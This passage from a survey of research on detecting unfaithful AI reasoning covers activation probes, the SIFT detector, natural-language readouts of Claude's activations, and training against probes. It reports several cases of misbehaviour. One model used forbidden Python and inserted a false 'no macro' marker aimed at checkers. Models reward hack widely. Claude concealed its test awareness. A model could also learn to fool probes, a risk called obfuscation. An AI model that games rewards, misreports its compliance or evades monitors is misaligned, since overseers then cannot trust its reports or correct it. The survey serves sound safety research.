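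The transfer to incorrect answers is also odd, since every hint-induced flip ends in a correct one. To investigate, Angdembay and colleagues compared the directions that separate the average activations of the two classes in each dataset. The direction for the flips was similar to the one for requested derivations (a cosine of 0.63), but neither aligned with the direction for the human-labelled errors. The transfer therefore seems to depend on smaller differences between activations, not on the most obvious difference between flips and genuine solutions. Preparing the activations differently lowered the average to 0.56 or 0.57.

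The pattern reversed when the hinted questions came from LogiQA. Llama's probes no longer transferred, while Qwen's reached 0.553 on the incorrect answers (p = 0.046) and 0.599 on the 37 of those traces that came from LogiQA (p = 0.016). Angdembay and colleagues call these results exploratory and did not correct for testing on three sets of traces. Qwen's probes had more flips to train on in LogiQA than in maths (129 against 70), which might explain their improvement, but Llama's also had more (231 against 185) and did worse. The LogiQA result suggests that Qwen's activations carry some information about unfaithful errors, which the probes trained on Qwen's human-labelled traces had failed to detect.

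Nobody can yet predict which constructed traces will produce a useful probe for a given model. The only way to find out is to test the probe on human-labelled traces, which researchers lack.

### A detector built for changing conditions

Mohammad and colleagues, whose theorem describes the limits of behavioural detectors, also built an internal detector called SIFT that is meant to keep working when conditions change. It records the activation h(ℓ, t) at every layer ℓ and step t of a trace, then summarises these activations in four ways:

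- Velocity is the size of the change from one layer to the next, ‖h(ℓ+1, t) − h(ℓ, t)‖.
- Drift is the size of the change from one step to the next, ‖h(ℓ, t+1) − h(ℓ, t)‖.
- Early commitment is the highest cosine, during the first half of the trace, between the last layer's activation and a direction that predicts the final answer.
- Attention stability measures how much the model's attention shifts between steps.

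A neural network turns these measurements into a faithfulness score. Its training penalises rules that work under only some conditions, and it gives no score to traces that look unlike its training data.

Mohammad and colleagues used 750 questions in mathematics, common sense and general reasoning, and varied the traces in ten ways. Seven should usually not affect a trace's faithfulness: paraphrasing it, reordering its steps, rewording a hint, translating it, and changing the reasoning budget, the model or the subject. The other three should affect it: adding a decisive cue, making the trace mention the cue, and truncating the trace. The table gives the AUROCs for SIFT and five simpler detectors.

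| Detector | Familiar conditions | New subject | New model | New language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of a cue (behavioural) | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Responses to edited traces (behavioural) | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Plain probe on the last layer | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Behavioural and internal features | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Attention stability alone | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
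| SIFT | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

The behavioural detectors are the most accurate under familiar conditions but lose the most accuracy when conditions change. The plain probe loses less and overtakes them, though on a new model it leads by only 0.02. This supports internal detectors but gives little support to SIFT in particular, which is at most 0.03 better than the plain probe after any of these changes. SIFT's smaller drop is partly due to its lower starting point.

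Removing the measure of early commitment lowers SIFT's AUROC under familiar conditions only slightly, from 0.75 to 0.73. Mohammad and colleagues treat an early readable answer as one input among several, not as direct evidence of unfaithfulness.

SIFT's verdicts were more stable than those of the other detectors. When a change should have made no difference, SIFT reversed 10% of its verdicts, compared with 25% for the plain probe. But it declined to judge 51% of the traces. A simpler alternative averaged four copies of the detector that combines behavioural and internal features, each trained from a different random seed. When SIFT and this alternative both judged 70% of the traces, SIFT's advantage was no longer significant (p = 0.21).

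Several of the paper's figures don't fit together, so even these results need caution. Its overall score is

score = coverage × 2(1 − v)s / ((1 − v) + s),

where coverage is the share of traces judged, v is the share of verdicts that change when they shouldn't, and s is the share that change when they should. The fraction can't exceed 1, so a detector that judges 49% of traces can't score above 0.49. The paper reports 0.72 for SIFT.

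The abstract also attributes over 80% of the detectors' instability to random seeds. In the paper's breakdown, this is true only of attention stability, where seeds account for 0.232 of a reversal rate of 0.282. For the other five detectors, the share is between 27% and 30%, so the changed conditions cause most of their instability. In a second set of results, SIFT's average AUROC is 0.58 on new models and 0.63 on new subjects, well below the 0.68 and 0.71 in the main comparison. These results also include scores for Claude 3 and GPT-4o, closed models whose activations outsiders can't read, although the limitations section describes all eight models as open to inspection and no larger than 8 billion parameters.

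### Tasks on which reading the trace falls short

Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues tested more directly what activations add to reading the text. Their post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, presents nine tasks where a text judge does poorly on new data. Most of the traces come from Qwen3-32B, a larger model than those in most probing studies. The judge, which they call a monitor, was GPT-5.2. They compared it with several kinds of probe and with TF-IDF, a simple text classifier that counts words and gives more weight to rarer ones.

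Because a single run may be a fluke, they based each label on many runs of the model from the same starting point. For example, a trace counted as about to end only if at least 45 of 50 continuations ended within a few dozen tokens.

| Task | What worked best on new data |
|---|---|
| Will the model stop reasoning soon? | Probes, with AUROCs above 0.90 |
| Will a frustrated Gemma model issue a command to delete itself? | Linear and sparse-autoencoder probes |
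| Will the trace raise or lower the confidence the model later reports? | Nothing clearly beat chance |
| Did a user's opinion sway the answer? | Word counts lost the least accuracy |
| Did a professor's opinion sway the answer? | An attention probe |
| Is this answer unusual for the model? | Most methods were close to chance |
| Is this trace unusually long for the question? | Text monitors, with an attention probe close behind |
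| How undecided is the model at this point? | Nothing worked |
| Which earlier sentences can be deleted without changing the answer? | No method did particularly well |

The tasks about a user's or professor's opinion come closest to testing faithfulness. In the professor task, the hint always points to the correct answer. Ivanova and colleagues also tried hints towards wrong answers, but the monitor reached AUROCs above 0.96 on these because it often only had to check whether the answer was right. This supports the suspicion that detectors in other hint experiments succeed partly by spotting wrong answers.

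They scored most tasks by multiplying the share of positive cases a method gets right by the share of negative cases it gets right. A method that gets 90% of the positives and 60% of the negatives right scores 0.54. Random guessing scores 0.25, and giving the same verdict every time scores 0. On the professor task, the methods compared as follows.

| Method | Familiar kinds of question | New questions about everyday physical tasks |
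|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 without examples | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Word counts | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Attention probe | 0.60 | 0.67 |

This is the clearest sign in the study that activations can help detect unfaithfulness on new data, but the new data came from only 20 questions. The labels also depend on how often the hint changes the model's answer to a question, so a probe might succeed by recognising questions the model is unsure about.

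Ivanova and colleagues found direct evidence of this problem in the user-opinion task. Probes and monitors trained on moral dilemmas both fell to chance on the combined score when tested on questions about whether a comment was sarcastic. A baseline that used only the model's uncertainty, measured by forcing an answer after every sentence, reached an AUROC of 0.83. A behavioural test was therefore competitive with their best methods.

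Averaged over the seven main tasks, the probes and word counts all scored higher than the monitors on new data. Word counts use no activations, so some of the probes' advantage probably comes from training on labelled examples, of which the monitors saw at most a handful. On the task of predicting when reasoning will stop, the monitors' main fault was answering yes too often, in 93% to 100% of the new cases. On the self-deletion task, the monitors that gave a confidence score had about the same AUROC as the probes, and had a lower combined score only because their cut-off was badly placed.

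Word counts are a fairer comparison for the probes because both learn from the same examples. On new data, a probe clearly beat word counts on the combined score in the professor and self-deletion tasks, but not in the user-opinion task.

Estimating the model's uncertainty also matters for studies of timing. An attention probe explained 42% of the variation in uncertainty on familiar questions, compared with 25% for the monitor. On four new datasets, every method typically did worse than always guessing the average. Ivanova and colleagues think the probes may still detect something about confidence and only get the scale wrong, since typical uncertainty differs greatly between the datasets. Either way, a probe that tracks uncertainty on one kind of question can't simply be used on another.

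### Reading Claude's activations as text

Anthropic has tried a different kind of readout on Claude Opus 4.6, a far more capable model than those in most of the probing studies. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes the method, which Anthropic calls a natural language autoencoder. One network turns an activation into a written description, and another rebuilds the activation from that description alone. Reinforcement learning trains them together to make the rebuilt activation match the original. Unlike a probe, this method doesn't require researchers to decide in advance which property to look for.

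In one safety test, Claude learned that an engineer planned to shut it down and was having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Claude refused on ethical grounds, and its trace didn't mention that the situation might be a test. But the descriptions of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". In ten of 16 evaluations, such descriptions showed signs of test awareness more than 5% of the time. In most of the 16, the model almost never wrote that it might be in a test.

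This shows that the trace left something out, but not that it was unfaithful. Claude may have represented the scenario as artificial and still refused for the ethical reasons it gave. To find out whether the suspicion affected the decision, researchers would have to remove the suspicion from the activations and see whether Claude still refused.

A case from another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, is closer to unfaithfulness. Its instructions prohibited macros and Python scripts, but it used Python and added a code variable stating that it had used no macro. The visible reasoning didn't discuss anyone checking the work, while the readout described the variable as a "compliance marker to signal to potential checkers". If that description is accurate, the visible reasoning left out why the model added the variable.

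The descriptions are often wrong in their details. The Decoder reports that they get general topics right about 64% of the time, but specific quotations or numbers only 24%. A phrase as specific as the one about checkers therefore needs support from other evidence. Other evidence has supported the method's readouts at least once. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the readouts indicated that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. Anthropic's researchers suspected that the training data paired English prompts with replies in other languages, and later found such data.

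Only Anthropic can check most of these findings on Claude, because outsiders can prompt a closed model and read its output but can't access the activations needed to probe it. Anthropic is releasing its code and trained readouts for open models, including Llama-3.3-70B, so other researchers can test the method on those models.

### Probes for reward hacking

Outsiders can now study how probes behave in large, capable models, because some of these models are open. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, examined three open models in *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026): Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max. Reward hacking means satisfying the measure of success without doing the intended task, for example by finding the answer key. Goodfire found it in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark.

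The researchers found a direction by taking the difference between average activations on simple, artificial code examples. To see what the direction represents, they looked for ordinary internet text that activated it strongly. They found passages about computers built to do well on speed tests and about a program that cheated by hiding information in images. This suggests that the direction represents gaming a measure in general, not just a feature of the artificial code.

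Goodfire reports that its probes detect reward hacking that text monitors miss and generalise well beyond their training data. The probes trained on requested derivations failed, but Goodfire's result suggests that artificial training examples can work for some properties. The comparison with monitors should include false alarms, since any detector can catch more cases by flagging more runs. With base rates this high, a detector that flagged every run would be right 50% to 96% of the time.

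A model can misbehave, for example by hacking its reward, and still produce a faithful trace. If it writes that it will look for the hidden tests and then does so, the trace is an accurate record of the process. A trace can also be unfaithful when the model does nothing wrong, as in the derivation of B. The probes are relevant to faithfulness mainly when a model hacks its reward and gives an innocent account in its trace. To measure how well the probes perform on those cases, researchers would have to separate the runs in which the model admits the hacking from those in which it doesn't.

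### Training against a probe

A developer could also use a detector to change how a model reasons. *Drop the Act* does this in four domains, with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters trained on R1's outputs. It trains a probe on the original model's activations to recognise "performative" steps, which are those the model writes after the first point where it gives the correct answer if forced to answer. The probe's AUROC on held-out data was between 0.92 and 0.99.

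The probe then acts as a filter during reinforcement learning. The model writes eight attempts at each problem, and a correct attempt normally earns a reward. A frozen copy of the original model reads each attempt, and the probe scores the copy's activations. If r is the usual reward, p̄ is the average score and τ is a threshold, then the new reward is

r′ = r if p̄ < τ, and 0 otherwise.

The model therefore gets no reward for a correct answer if the probe detects too much performative reasoning in the trace. The table compares the results with those of the same training without the filter. For the last column, a language model that couldn't see the probe's scores compared one trace from each version and chose the one with more padding relative to its length.

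| Test problems | Flagged by the probe, without → with filter | Accuracy, without → with filter | Unfiltered trace judged more padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 3 → 0 of 500 traces | 77.8% → 83.0% | 71% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 35 → 10 of 131 traces | 21.4% → 18.3% | 57% |
| Use of software tools | 52.7% → 46.8% of planning blocks | 52.9% → 55.9% | 72% |
| Exam questions (MMLU-Redux) | 8 → 4 of 500 traces | 62.4% → 62.4% | 58% |

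The paper reports that performative reasoning fell by between 11% and 100%, but the 100% is a drop from three traces to none. Only the programming result is a clear change. In programming, a length penalty shortened the traces more than the filter did but raised the share flagged by the probe from 27% to 37%, so the filter did more than favour short traces. The paper also claims that accuracy was preserved or improved. For programming, this claim relies on the best score during training, which rose from 30% to 37%, but at the end of training the filtered model solved 24 problems and the unfiltered one solved 28.

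The probe was used both to shape the training and to measure its success, so the independent judges' ratings matter. GPT-4.1, applying a written definition of faithfulness, rated 49% of the unfiltered programming traces as faithful and 73% of the filtered ones. The padding results are less supportive. The judge's ratings showed a large difference on school maths, where the probe had detected almost nothing to remove, and the smallest difference on programming, where the probe's score had changed most. The probe and the judge therefore seem to measure partly different things.

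Even complete success would not make the reasoning faithful in the sense an auditor needs, because the filter penalises genuine checks made late in the reasoning and misses hints that influence it earlier. A trace that never reaches the correct answer also has no performative steps by definition.

Training against a probe can also make it unreliable, because the model might learn to produce activations that the probe scores as harmless while its behaviour stays the same. *Drop the Act* cites work by Gupta and Jenner (2025) on this risk, which researchers call obfuscation, and guards against it by running the probe on the frozen copy instead of the model in training. Changes to the trained model's activations can then affect the score only if they also change the text.

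The paper ran forced answering on new programming traces to test whether the original probe could still sort them. The probe scored 1.000 before, during and after training. It had scored only 0.928 on held-out data, so these traces were probably easier to sort, and the perfect score could hide a loss of accuracy on harder ones. A new probe trained on the updated model's activations also measured a drop in performative reasoning, from 0.290 to 0.069. This is better evidence against obfuscation, although it comes from a single training run.

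Using a frozen copy avoids part of the risk but loses the main advantage of an internal test, because the copy's only information about how the trained model produced the trace comes from the text. To penalise a hidden influence that leaves no sign in the text, a developer would have to read the activations of the model being trained, and training could then reward the model for changing those activations.
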